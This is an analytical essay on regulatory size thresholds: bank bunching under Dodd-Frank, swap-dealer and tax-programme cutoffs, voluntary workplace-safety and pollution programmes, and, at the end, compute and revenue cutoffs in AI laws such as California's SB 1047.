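Banks told Congress that crossing the Dodd-Frank size thresholds would be expensive. Their behaviour gives a separate estimate of the cost, because a bank that limits its size to avoid a rule gives up some profit. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) used bunching below the thresholds to measure what the rules cost.

In the model that Alvero and colleagues set out, a bank has to offer higher interest rates to attract more deposits, so the last part of its growth adds little profit. Crossing a threshold costs it a fixed share of its profit. A bank that would naturally be slightly above the threshold does better to stop just below it, while a much larger bank accepts the cost. In between is a bank that would do equally well either way. If T is the threshold and S is the size this bank would have chosen without the rule,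 the model implies that

Cost as a share of profit = 1 − (T/S) × (1 + ln(S/T))

Suppose the threshold is $50 billion. If the bank that is indifferent between staying at the threshold and exceeding it would otherwise have had $55 billion in assets, the formula gives a cost of about 0.4% of profit. The cost rises to about 1.5% if the bank would have had $60 billion, and to about 15% if it would have had $100 billion. Researchers can therefore estimate the cost from the size distribution. A small cost should produce a cluster of banks just below the threshold and a gap just above it, while a very large cost should empty a wide range above it.

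The formula also shows why visible bunching is weak evidence of a heavy burden. By staying below the threshold, the $55 billion bank gives up 9% of its size but only 0.4% of its profit, so even a modest cost is enough to keep it there.

Alvero and colleagues found that the costs were substantial but significantly lower than banks' estimates. Columbia Business School, where Xiao teaches, concluded that banks can win deregulation by overstating their costs. The study gives reason to doubt banks' figures, but it measures only the cost to banks. Whether a threshold is too low also depends on the harm that the rules prevent, which bunching does not measure.

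Banks respond to much smaller thresholds too. The Community Reinvestment Act, which requires regulators to assess how well banks serve their local communities, long had lighter tests for banks with less than $250 million of assets. Larger banks faced a fuller review of their lending, plus tests of their investments and services. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) describes a study that found that banks managed their assets to stay just under the threshold.

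Bunching can also affect borrowers. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that, after the Dodd-Frank Act, banks just below its thresholds grew more slowly and charged more for loans than other banks. Some of the cost of a threshold therefore falls on customers of banks that the rules do not cover.

Banks can also respond by merging, and Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti have studied bank acquisitions around these thresholds. If part of the compliance cost is fixed, a bank with $49 billion in assets has a reason to avoid growing to $51 billion, where it would pay all of that fixed cost for very little growth. Buying a bank with $20 billion in assets would spread the same cost over $69 billion. A threshold can therefore discourage some banks from growing while encouraging others to merge.

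There is some sign of banks bunching just below the current thresholds. The analyst quoted by Banking Dive thought that US Bancorp had been selling and repackaging assets to delay reaching $700 billion, where the second-strictest category begins. SVB instead lobbied for a higher threshold and kept growing, so a study of bunching would not have detected how much it wanted to avoid the rules.

### The exemption for small swap dealers

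A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments. For example, a company with a floating-rate loan may agree to pay a bank a fixed rate in return for a floating rate. The loan amount used to calculate the payments is called the swap's notional amount, and it is usually far more than either side can lose.

Dodd-Frank required firms that deal in swaps to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and follow rules on capital, record-keeping and the treatment of customers. It also directed the CFTC to exempt firms that did only minimal dealing. In December 2010, the CFTC and SEC jointly proposed limiting the exemption to firms with no more than $100 million of notional amount, 20 swaps and 15 customers over 12 months. A single swap on a $100 million loan would have reached the dollar limit.

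Energy companies and smaller banks, which offered swaps to customers alongside their main business, were among those that asked for a much higher limit. In 2012 the CFTC set it at $8 billion of swaps a year, equivalent to 80 swaps of $100 million each. According to JD Supra, the limit was due to fall to $3 billion at the end of 2017, but the CFTC postponed the reduction to the end of 2019. The CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018) then cancelled the reduction and fixed the limit at $8 billion.

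The CFTC's commissioners approved the final rule unanimously. According to Mondaq, the CFTC estimated that with the limit at $8 billion, dealer regulation covered about 98% of swap transactions, and that lowering it to $3 billion would add very little. Commissioner Berkovitz supported the change because it relied on extensive data analysis (*Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the De Minimis Exception*, 2018).

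This is a much better reason than anyone gave for the $250 billion cutoff in the bank debate. If cutting the limit to $3 billion would bring in only a small part of the market, the newly included firms would pay the fixed costs of registration for little public benefit. But the 98% figure includes every swap with a registered dealer on at least one side, even when the other side is an exempt firm. The customers of exempt firms are mostly in the other 2%, where neither side is a registered dealer.

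The data also came too late to justify the original increase. Regulators had no comprehensive records of swap trading in 2010 or 2012, because Dodd-Frank itself created the reporting system. The CFTC therefore raised the threshold from $100 million to $8 billion, after industry requests, when nobody could measure what the increase would leave out. The later figures suggest that the increase did little harm, and that the CFTC's original proposal would have registered many firms that hardly mattered to the market as a whole.

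### Different tests for different risks

The CFTC's test measures how much activity a rule covers. This works when harm is roughly proportional to activity, as it is when a dealer misleads a customer or fails to keep records, but it works badly for banks because one failure can spread. SVB had about 1% of US banking assets when it failed, so a threshold that exempted only SVB would have covered about 99% of the industry and done very well on the CFTC's test.

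SVB's danger came from more than its size. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 94% of its deposits were uninsured. Most of these belonged to technology companies that shared the same investors and could all withdraw their money at once. A regulator could have measured both the uninsured share and the bank's growth from reports it already received. Either measure would have singled out SVB when it had $60 billion of assets, without bringing every other bank of that size under the full rules.

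The evidence of industry influence is strong in both cases, and stronger than for the SEC's minimum for investment banks. Firms asked for higher cutoffs and got them. It is harder to show that policy moved away from the public interest, which Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires. For swap dealers, the regulator's later data mostly support the higher limit. For banks, adjusting the original cutoff for economic growth justified only about $70 billion in 2018, and nobody who asked for $250 billion offered a calculation that led to it. The bank threshold is therefore the better candidate for capture. But regional banks persuaded elected legislators and some Fed officials in public, with arguments that were partly right. The law also left the Fed free to apply the stricter standards to banks with more than $100 billion in assets, so the Fed itself chose the lighter rules that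 SVB faced at that size.

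## Tax programmes that admit only large companies

In 2015 Italy opened a voluntary tax programme to companies with at least €10 billion in annual turnover. It has since lowered the minimum in four steps to €500 million, and plans to lower it to €100 million in 2028. The United States has run a similar programme since 2005 with a minimum of only $10 million in assets, so its other conditions do more than the minimum to keep companies out.

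Both programmes are examples of cooperative compliance, in which a company raises doubtful tax questions with the tax authority before filing its return. Suppose a company sells a patent to a foreign affiliate for $80 million and isn't sure that the tax rules allow that price. Ordinarily, it would file its return and might learn years later that auditors disagreed, by which time it would also owe interest and penalties. Under cooperative compliance, it shows officials the contract before filing. If they agree on a price, the company files on that basis and a later audit can skip the question.

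Companies join mainly to get early certainty about their taxes. Accounting Today's *GAO Finds IRS Corporate Tax Compliance Goals Vague* reported in 2013 that audits of large US corporations took four years on average, and that appeals could add more time. The tax authority learns of questions it might have missed, and hopes to move auditors to riskier companies.

### Getting into the American programme

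The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) calls its programme the Compliance Assurance Process (CAP). Under the IRS's *Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) eligibility and suitability criteria*, a new applicant must

- have at least $10 million of assets,
- supply quarterly accounts and audited annual accounts of its own, not its parent's,
- have no more than three tax years open for examination, which the IRS must expect to close within 12 months, and
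- not be in an investigation or lawsuit that would limit the IRS's access to its current tax records.

CAP's $10 million threshold reflects how the IRS divides its work. The division that runs CAP also audits large companies, and it covers corporations with at least $10 million in assets, according to a GAO report on how it selects audits. The threshold therefore admits any company that the division would audit anyway.

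The limit on open years is probably harder to meet. If the IRS audits a company every year and each audit takes four years, the company has about four years open at any time. It would have to settle some of them before it could apply. Companies with long-running disputes, which might gain most from early certainty, are therefore among the least likely to qualify.

Until recently, eligibility depended more on ownership than on size. The IRS (2023) required new applicants to the 2024 programme to be publicly traded. A year later, the IRS (2024) opened the programme to privately held corporations, including foreign-owned ones. Before that change, a listed company with $15 million of assets could apply but a private one with $5 billion could not.

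The IRS can also turn away a company for its behaviour. Warning signs include slow or incomplete answers, late disclosure of an important issue, and "frequently filing claims or requesting appeals". The last is awkward because taxpayers have a right to appeal. Since the IRS can exclude companies that dispute often, members should also have fewer disputes than other companies even if the programme prevents none.

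Few of the companies above the asset minimum have joined. The pilot started with 17 in 2005 and had grown to about 140 by 2011.

### What US auditors found

Two government auditors examined CAP in 2013. One of them, TIGTA, the inspector general for the IRS, found that the IRS had designed and tested the programme well and was following its own procedures. IRS statistics also showed shorter audits. But TIGTA (2013) concluded that the IRS still needed a plan to find out whether the benefits justified the costs.

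The extra tax that auditors collect from members would be a poor measure of those benefits, because a programme that works should leave less for auditors to find. If IRS staff talk a company out of a $5 million underpayment before it files, the government gets the same money sooner, but a count of the tax recovered in later audits would not include it.

But auditors would also find little if the IRS spent its time on companies that would have filed accurate returns anyway. Choosing between these explanations requires an estimate of what members would have paid outside the programme, which the shorter audits do not provide.

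GAO interviewed IRS officials and tax experts, and held focus groups with corporate tax executives and IRS audit staff. It reported that officials and outside experts generally agreed on CAP's potential benefits. But the IRS had not evaluated whether the programme was meeting its goals, had no measures for some of them, and had not tested whether to expand it. According to Compliance Week, participants and IRS officials also complained of too little cooperation and urgency, a serious problem for a programme that depends on settling questions before a filing deadline.

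Most of the savings in staff time were supposed to come in a later phase called Compliance Maintenance, when the IRS reviews less of a trusted company's return. The IRS agreed with GAO's recommendations that it plan how to move more companies into this phase, set targets, and record how many issues it settled and how much staff time it saved.

The shorter audits are weak evidence that CAP works, because the companies that join may have had shorter audits anyway. Suppose audits take two years at companies with simple tax affairs and five at companies with complicated ones, and CAP changes neither. If the simple companies join and the complicated ones don't, members' audits will still be three years shorter. CAP's entry conditions make this likely, since they favour companies with up-to-date records and few disputes. A fairer comparison would follow companies before and after they joined, alongside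 similar companies that applied but were not admitted.

### Italy's minimum since 2015

Italy's revenue agency tested cooperative compliance in a 2013 pilot. According to Agenzia delle Entrate's *Nuovo regime di adempimento collaborativo* (2026), 84 companies took part, and the minimum turnover was €100 million. When the government made the programme permanent in 2015, it raised the minimum to €10 billion, or €1 billion for companies from the pilot.

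| Years | Minimum turnover | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | €10 billion (€1 billion for pilot companies) | Legislative decree, 5 August 2015 |
| 2020–2021 | €5 billion | Ministerial decree, 30 March 2020 |
| 2022–2023 | €1 billion | Ministerial decree, 31 January 2022 |
| 2024–2025 | €750 million | Legislative decree, 30 December 2023 |
| 2026–2027 | €500 million | Same decree |
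| From 2028 | €100 million | Same decree |

The €1 billion minimum was meant to last through 2024, but the government replaced it a year early in *Decreto legislativo 30 dicembre 2023 n. 221* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2024).

The agency admitted 31 companies in 2024 and 79 in 2025, which brought the total to 221, according to Agenzia delle Entrate (2026). That leaves about 111 admitted before 2024. The minimum was €750 million in both 2024 and 2025, so a further cut cannot explain why admissions more than doubled. Some companies that became eligible in 2024 may have needed a year to prepare, but the programme had also become more attractive and easier to enter by other routes.

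Members had always been able to get early answers. The reform added several benefits:

- The agency charges no administrative penalty on a tax risk that the company disclosed fully and in time, and the company is not exposed to prosecution for an inaccurate return over it.
- The agency has two years less to reopen a return if outside professionals have certified the company's tax controls, and three years less if the company also obtains a further certificate for its taxes.
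- Before rejecting a company's position, the agency must send a draft answer and allow at least 30 days for a reply.
- New members can disclose problems from earlier years within 120 days of admission, and get the same protection from penalties.

None of this protects fraud. A member that breaks its commitments normally gets 120 days to put things right before the agency expels it.

The number of admissions shows how many companies want these benefits, but not whether disputes have fallen or tax payments have risen. Italy's fixed cutoffs could allow a better test of those effects than the American data. In 2026, researchers could compare all companies slightly above €500 million with all those slightly below, whether or not they joined. The two groups should be similar apart from eligibility, so this would avoid comparing companies keen to join with everyone else.

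However, low membership would make an effect hard to detect. If 5% of the companies above the size threshold join and membership halves their disputes, disputes in the whole group fall by only 2.5%. Companies below the threshold can also join by other routes, which would further weaken the comparison.

### Which smaller companies can get certainty

A company below the minimum can join if its group includes a company that meets the minimum and runs a single system of tax controls. Since August 2024, this rule has covered all companies under common control, not only those that file a combined tax return. In 2026, a subsidiary with €5 million of turnover can therefore join through a parent with €600 million, while an independent company with €450 million cannot.

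Merrill Lynch asked the SEC for a similar arrangement in 2004, so that its smaller brokers could use the risk models. The SEC refused because it worried that a parent's money might be out of reach if the smaller broker failed. A tax authority has less reason to worry about this, because it is checking the controls that produce the tax return, and one department often runs those controls for the whole group. The Italian rule makes administrative sense, but it gives subsidiaries of large groups an advantage over independent companies of the same size.

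An independent company of any size can also enter by making an investment of at least €15 million with significant effects on employment, provided it first obtained a ruling on the tax treatment and follows it.

Italy now offers the rest a second scheme, which RegFollower describes as open to companies with turnover under €500 million. A company that sets up a system for finding and managing its tax risks and notifies the tax agency avoids administrative and criminal penalties on any risk it raises in a ruling request before filing. Under rules issued by Agenzia delle Entrate (2026), if the agency asks for missing documents or corrections, the company has six months to supply them or it loses the option.

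The complaint that only large companies can get certainty about their tax is weaker than it was, but still partly right. Smaller companies can now get protection from penalties, which takes little of the agency's staff time, but not continuous discussions with a specialist team or the shorter period for reopening returns. The SEC drew a similar distinction in 2004, setting a lower entry threshold for investment banks that wanted only a recognised supervisor than for those that also wanted to use their own risk models.

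Even when smaller companies become eligible, joining will cost them more relative to their size. Every new member must have an independent lawyer or accountant certify its tax controls, and must renew the certificate every three years. The controls must also cover accounting risks that affect tax. The agency accepts the financial reporting controls that Italian or US law requires of many listed companies, so those companies have already done much of the work. A family-owned company with €120 million of turnover may have to build such controls from scratch.

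Companies admitted before the reform need only confirmation that their controls work in practice, not the full certificate. Those whose financial year matches the calendar year must obtain this confirmation by the end of 2026. This favours existing members, much as the 2006 rating agency law exempted already recognised agencies from finding ten customers to vouch for them. The advantage is small in both cases. In the tax programme, the tax agency had already examined the companies' controls before admitting them.

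### Why Italy lowered the minimum

The government's stated aim was to bring more companies into voluntary compliance. The 2023 law that ordered the reform called for faster progress in reducing the minimum, which implies that the reduction was already under way. Agenzia delle Entrate also says that disclosure makes its checks quicker and frees staff for riskier taxpayers. Its history of the minimums names no company or association that asked for a particular figure.

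Business groups were involved in carrying out the reform. In 2025 the agency presented the programme in seven cities with local branches of Confindustria, Italy's main employers' association. In Milan it said that more than 11,000 companies could qualify from 2028 (Agenzia delle Entrate, 2025). The agency also wrote its 2026 guidance after discussions with members, trade associations and the professional bodies whose members can sell the certificates. But the decree had already set the minimums by then, so these contacts are not evidence that anyone lobbied for those minimums.

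If the largest companies wanted to keep the programme for themselves, they failed. They may not have cared, because they lose little when a rival gets an early answer about its taxes, much less than when it gets a lighter capital requirement. New members could still hurt them by slowing the agency's replies, which would give them a reason to ask for more staff as well as a higher minimum size.

Experience and standardisation made a lower minimum more practical. At first each company designed its own system of tax controls and the agency judged it. In January 2025 the agency published a standard model based on ten years of running the programme, and outside professionals now do part of the checking at the company's expense. But the 2013 pilot had already used a €100 million minimum, so companies of that size could take part before the agency had this experience.

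Staff capacity probably explains the slow pace better than it explains the decision to lower the minimum. The government set the schedule in December 2023, but the specialist directorate that now runs the programme opened only in April 2026, with 350 new officials. That would be more than one new official for each of the 221 member companies. If a tenth of the 11,000 eligible companies joined, each new official would have to cover about three, and the early answers that attract companies could take longer.

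The €100 million target is also the turnover at which Italy classes a company as a large taxpayer. In 2028, Italy's cutoff will therefore match the national tax authority's definition of a large company, as the cutoff in the United States already does.

The American programme also shows that a low minimum does little to widen access without enough staff. In 2016 the IRS stopped taking new applicants while it reviewed the programme, and it admitted none until 2020. Its large-business division has since lost 1,943 jobs, or 28% of its staff, according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*. The IRS (2026) is still taking applications for 2027 from companies with $10 million of assets, but it can admit only as many as its remaining staff can handle.

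## Voluntary programmes in workplace safety and pollution control

Most voluntary programmes that US regulators run for factories set no minimum size for members. They admit workplaces for their safety or environmental record, or invite companies to join, but large companies have joined far more often than small ones. Researchers have found little good evidence that members cut pollution faster than similar non-members, although one industry programme seems to have prevented accidents.

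### Getting into the safety programme

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, set up its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) in 1982 for workplaces whose safety systems exceed its standards. According to GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a workplace must

- have had a full safety system in place for at least a year,
- have injury and illness rates below its industry's average for at least one of the past three years,
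- have no enforcement action under way, and
- have had no wilful violations in the past three years.

Three to five reviewers then spend about four days at the site checking records and interviewing workers. Some reviewers are volunteers who work at other member sites. Once OSHA approves a workplace, it stops routine inspections but still inspects after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

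VPP sites are much larger than ordinary workplaces. GAO's figures imply that the average private workplace in the United States had about 13 workers, while the median VPP site in 2008 had 145. The fixed costs of written procedures, training and hazard tracking probably put off many smaller workplaces. OSHA tries to keep these costs down, and its *VPP Application Instructions* tell applicants that small businesses often run excellent systems with relatively little documentation.

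The programme has also moved towards smaller sites. Between 2003 and 2008, OSHA gave each region targets for new members, and the number of sites rose from 1,039 to 2,174. The share with 100 workers or fewer rose from 28% to 39%. By mid-2019, nearly half the sites in the part of the programme OSHA runs directly (654) had fewer than 100 workers.

However, a small site can belong to a very large employer. In 2008, 157 of the members were post offices and other postal facilities. The figures therefore show that small workplaces can meet the conditions, but they do not show how many small companies did.

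### Deaths at exemplary workplaces

In January 2009, OSHA's *Revisions to the Voluntary Protection Programs* described the success of the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) as "well documented". Four months later, GAO reported that OSHA had never properly measured that success and could not be sure that VPP members qualified for membership.

GAO reviewed the 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. After a death, OSHA's regional offices were supposed to review the site's safety system and decide whether the site should stay in the programme. The programme's files contained no record of these reviews. GAO found from interviews and inspection files that five sites had withdrawn, OSHA had put five on one-year conditional status, and OSHA had let 17 continue until their next scheduled review. OSHA had not yet reviewed the other three because investigations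 were unfinished. One of the 17 had had three separate fatal accidents. Another stayed in the top tier after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death.

Thirty-two deaths in more than five years is not a high number for a programme that covered several hundred thousand workers. The more worrying finding is that sites rarely lost their membership after a death. As with the SEC and Bear Stearns, the supervisor seldom acted on the information it had, although it had the power to do so.

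GAO also found that 12% of sites had a three-year injury or illness rate above their industry's average. One site reported a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. These figures may be too low. Where GAO could compare the rates sites reported with those OSHA noted on its visits, 35% did not match. Some employees also said managers used the programme's requirements to pressure workers not to report injuries. Any programme that selects members by records they keep themselves risks under-reporting.

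OSHA's main evidence of success was that members' injury rates were about half their industries' averages, a comparison it still publishes. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs* puts the 2024 rate at 53% below average across 1,006 sites. But a workplace must have a below-average rate to join. Suppose injury rates in an industry are spread evenly from 0 to 6 per 100 workers, with an average of 3. If OSHA admits every workplace below 3, its members will average 1.5, or 50% below the industry average, even if the programme has no effect.

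A fair test of the programme would compare its members with similar workplaces outside it, and OSHA had not done one. OSHA had hired Gallup to study the programme, but only 34% of sites completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers.

OSHA agreed with GAO's recommendations. In June 2009 the U.S. Department of Labor announced an evaluation of the programme, and that August OSHA's acting head ordered regional offices to tighten the programme's administration (Barab (2009), in *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*). The number of sites OSHA supervises directly peaked at about 1,700 around 2010 and fell to 1,398 by 2019. Stricter administration may have contributed to the decline, and so may a shortage of staff, since several regional administrators had told GAO that they could not easily handle more sites.

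### Free advice for small employers

OSHA also pays for a consultation programme, which is generally limited to employers with no more than about 250 workers at the site and 500 in the whole company. An employer can ask for a free visit from a safety consultant, who usually works for a state agency. The consultant does not issue fines, but the employer must agree to correct any serious hazards. Workplaces that then meet a higher standard can enter a recognition scheme, which exempts them from routine inspections for a time.

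The limit reserves public help for employers that are unlikely to have their own safety specialists. A company with 10,000 workers can afford to hire one, and without a limit it might take up consultants' time that an 80-person workshop needs more. Large companies can still seek lighter inspection through VPP, and the workshop can apply to either programme. If VPP had been the only programme and had set a minimum size, small employers would have had nothing to apply to.

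### Inviting the largest polluters first

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, such as benzene, lead and mercury. It called the programme 33/50 after its targets, which were to cut releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Companies that joined set their own goals, and the EPA did not penalise those that missed them or dropped out. The main inducement to join was good publicity.

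The EPA did not exclude small companies, but it invited the largest polluters first and followed up with them most. The figures in this table come from the programme's final record, by EPA (1999):

| Invitation | Companies | Joined | Share that joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1991 (largest releases) | 509 | 328 | 64% |
| July 1991 | 4,534 | 819 | 18% |
| 1992 to 1994 | 2,512 | 140 | 6% |
| Never contacted | 2,612 | 7 | 0.3% |

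The EPA concentrated on the first group, which made up 5% of eligible companies but produced two-thirds of the releases. This gave the agency most of the administrative advantage of a high entry threshold while still admitting 966 companies from outside the group.

The table cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of attention, because the EPA invited the largest polluters first and pursued them most persistently. Seema Arora and Timothy Cason tried to separate the two in *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, published in *Resources*. They found that companies with more employees were more likely to join, other things being equal, and that the intensity of EPA contact also mattered.

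### Did 33/50 reduce pollution?

The country reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. Between 1988 and 1995, members cut their releases by 64% and non-members by 40%, which looks like a clear success.

But future members were already cutting releases faster than other companies before the programme began in 1991. The EPA's figures imply that future members' releases fell by about 11% a year between 1988 and 1990, compared with 4% for other companies. Between 1990 and 1995, the rates were about 15% and 8.5%, so non-members sped up slightly more. The biggest reductions were in ozone-depleting chemicals, which the United States was phasing out anyway under an international treaty.

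The best argument for the programme is that it may have helped non-members too. Arora and Cason suggested that cleaner substitutes developed for members became available to everyone. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 47% between 1990 and 1995, while releases of other reported chemicals fell by 25%. Before then, both had fallen at about the same rate. If the benefits did spread, comparing members with non-members would understate them. The treaty could explain part of the difference between the two groups of chemicals, though releases of the chemicals it did not cover also halved between 1988 and 1995.

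Statistical comparisons of members and non-members have produced conflicting results. In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), Khanna and Damon found that the programme led to significant reductions among chemical companies. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna argued in 2007 that this effect disappears once researchers account for changes over time that affected all companies.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 plants owned by 197 companies that had all joined the programme. Only some of the plants had made their own commitment to the EPA. Plants with more pollution were more likely to commit, but commitment was not associated with any fall in releases. This design removes many differences between companies, but it would miss a real effect if joining led a company to clean up all its plants, including those that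 had made no commitment.

In *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), Bi and Khanna compared a wider group of plants, including those of companies that never joined, and found significantly faster reductions among participants. The effect was weaker when they counted every plant of a member company as a participant, which should not have happened if companies had cleaned up all their plants equally. Company-wide improvement therefore does not easily reconcile the two studies. The programme may have produced some extra reductions, but certainly less than the gap between 64% and 40% suggests.

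### Performance Track and its outgoing members

In 2000 the EPA started a more selective programme, the National Environmental Performance Track. Applicants needed a good record of environmental compliance, an environmental management system, and commitments to improve further and keep the public informed. In return, the EPA made members a lower priority for routine inspections and took membership into account when setting penalties. It closed the programme in 2009.

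The EPA presented members of the programme as top environmental performers. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash compared them with similar plants that had not joined, and found little sign that members performed better. Members stood out more for their willingness to deal with outsiders, such as regulators and local residents. This makes sense, since managers who enjoy working with officials find membership less of a burden and recognition more rewarding. Membership was therefore little help to the EPA in deciding which plants it could safely inspect less.

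### Responsible Care: who joined

The chemical industry's main trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The association supervised the programme itself and required all its members to take part, so companies could avoid it only by staying out of the association.

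Responsible Care recommended more than 100 management practices but did not require companies to meet any particular level of emissions. Companies graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the programme's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no companies for poor performance in the programme's first decade.

Companies with poor records may join such a programme to share the group's good name, since outsiders cannot easily tell members apart. Companies may also put in less effort once they have joined, because membership protects them from criticism. But meetings with better-run companies might teach poor performers how to improve or embarrass them into doing so.

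King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested these possibilities on about 1,500 chemical companies with 3,606 plants, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type.

Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than expected, were in dirtier parts of the industry, were larger or had well-known names. About 9% of companies belonged in 1990. For a company with that average chance, King and Lenox's estimates imply that having eight times as many employees would raise the chance to about 19%, while polluting one standard deviation more than expected for its size and type would raise it to only about 12%.

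King and Lenox also found no evidence that dirty companies were joining in large numbers after 1990 or that clean ones were leaving. This counts against the idea that poor performers gradually take over such a programme. Large, dirty companies may have belonged to the association for years for other reasons, such as its lobbying, and entered Responsible Care through that membership.

### What members did next

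Members improved no faster than other companies, and possibly more slowly. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. Measured against similar plants, members fell behind by about 6% of a standard deviation a year. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, so they warned against concluding that membership made companies worse. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members.

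*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered a longer period, 1988 to 2001, with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies. It also dealt more directly with the problem that members differ from non-members. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the method with the example of Dow Chemical. If Dow faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join Responsible Care, and its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so researchers can use it to isolate the effect of membership on the Louisiana plant.

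By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme, and raised pollution relative to the plant's size by 15.1%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase from membership offset roughly four years of decline.

The method fails if Dow uses what it learns in New Jersey to cut pollution in Louisiana as well. The 15.9% estimate also depends on the sample and the model, since the earlier draft, with fewer plants, found no significant average effect. It is therefore less reliable than the broader finding, common to all three analyses, that membership did not reduce pollution.

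The results for accidents were much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method and found that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% on the same base, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

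The difference between pollution and accidents probably comes from who is harmed. An explosion destroys a company's equipment, injures its workers and makes the news, so a company has good reason to use what it learns from other programme members. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people, and few of them notice which company is responsible.

### Do outside audits help?

King and Lenox thought that self-regulation needed informed outsiders who could check on companies and punish those that cheated. Their example was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear companies set up after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But the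 nuclear industry had few companies and little competition, so the institute's success may be hard to copy.

From 2005, every member of Responsible Care had to be certified by an independent auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that the requirement had no discernible effect on emissions on average.

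One likely reason is that the programme's codes concerned management practices, so a plant could have the right committees, training and paperwork, and pass its audit, while its emissions stayed the same. The nuclear institute could also turn to a regulator with the power to close a plant. The evidence fits King and Lenox's view that somebody must be able to impose a penalty, but it comes mainly from one unusual industry. The evidence gives little support to the idea that audits alone are enough.

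### Size and willingness to join

Larger companies were more likely to join 33/50 and Responsible Care, although neither programme had an entry threshold. Arora and Cason suggest that large companies have more customers to impress and more shareholders pressing them to act. Companies with many plants were also more likely to belong to Responsible Care.

A high entry threshold would therefore have excluded mostly companies that were unlikely to volunteer. It would also have excluded some that did join, including many of the 966 companies that joined 33/50 from outside the first group.

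A size threshold would also not have selected companies that respond better to membership. In the earlier version of their study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested whether the effect of Responsible Care on pollution relative to plant size varied with the size of the plant or the company, and found no significant difference. The effect did vary with how dirty a plant had been, with the dirtiest plants the most likely to improve after joining and cleaner ones tending to get worse. A regulator choosing which plants to recruit would therefore have learned more from their past emissions than from their number of employees.

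## Compute and revenue cutoffs in AI laws

Laws on the most powerful AI models apply mainly to developers above a certain size, so their cutoffs are coverage thresholds. In 2024 California's legislature tried to measure size by the amount and cost of the computing used to train a model. California and New York now combine computing with the developer's annual revenue. Investors in AI startups had asked for a revenue test before either law was final, but lawmakers had other reasons to adopt one, and trade groups for large technology companies opposed it.

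### What each cutoff measures

| Quantity | What it measures | When a developer knows it | How a developer could stay below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train the model | Roughly, before training | Train a smaller model, find more efficient methods, or train on a larger model's answers (distillation) |
| Training cost | The price of that computing | Roughly, before training | Find cheaper computing, or build on somebody else's model |
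| Revenue | The company's sales in a year | At the end of the year | Delay selling, or give the model away |
| Users | People or businesses using the model | After release | Limit access, or publish the model so that nobody has to register |

Lawmakers have most often based cutoffs on training compute. A common estimate of it is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, or FLOP. That is above the European Union's cutoff of 10^25 but well below the usual American cutoff of 10^26.

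Revenue is easier to check than compute, but a revenue cutoff can be slow to cover a new company. If a law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company that starts selling in January has no revenue that counts until the following January. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue either, so a laboratory that has raised $5 billion but sells nothing has no revenue under the law.

The state laws' cutoffs do not depend on the number of users. EU officials can take that number into account, but Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a developer may not know how many people use an open-weight model.

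### The joint test in California's vetoed bill

California's Senate Bill 1047 covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), also covered companies that adapted a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. The 10^26 threshold matched the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, the $100 million test was designed to exclude small companies' models.

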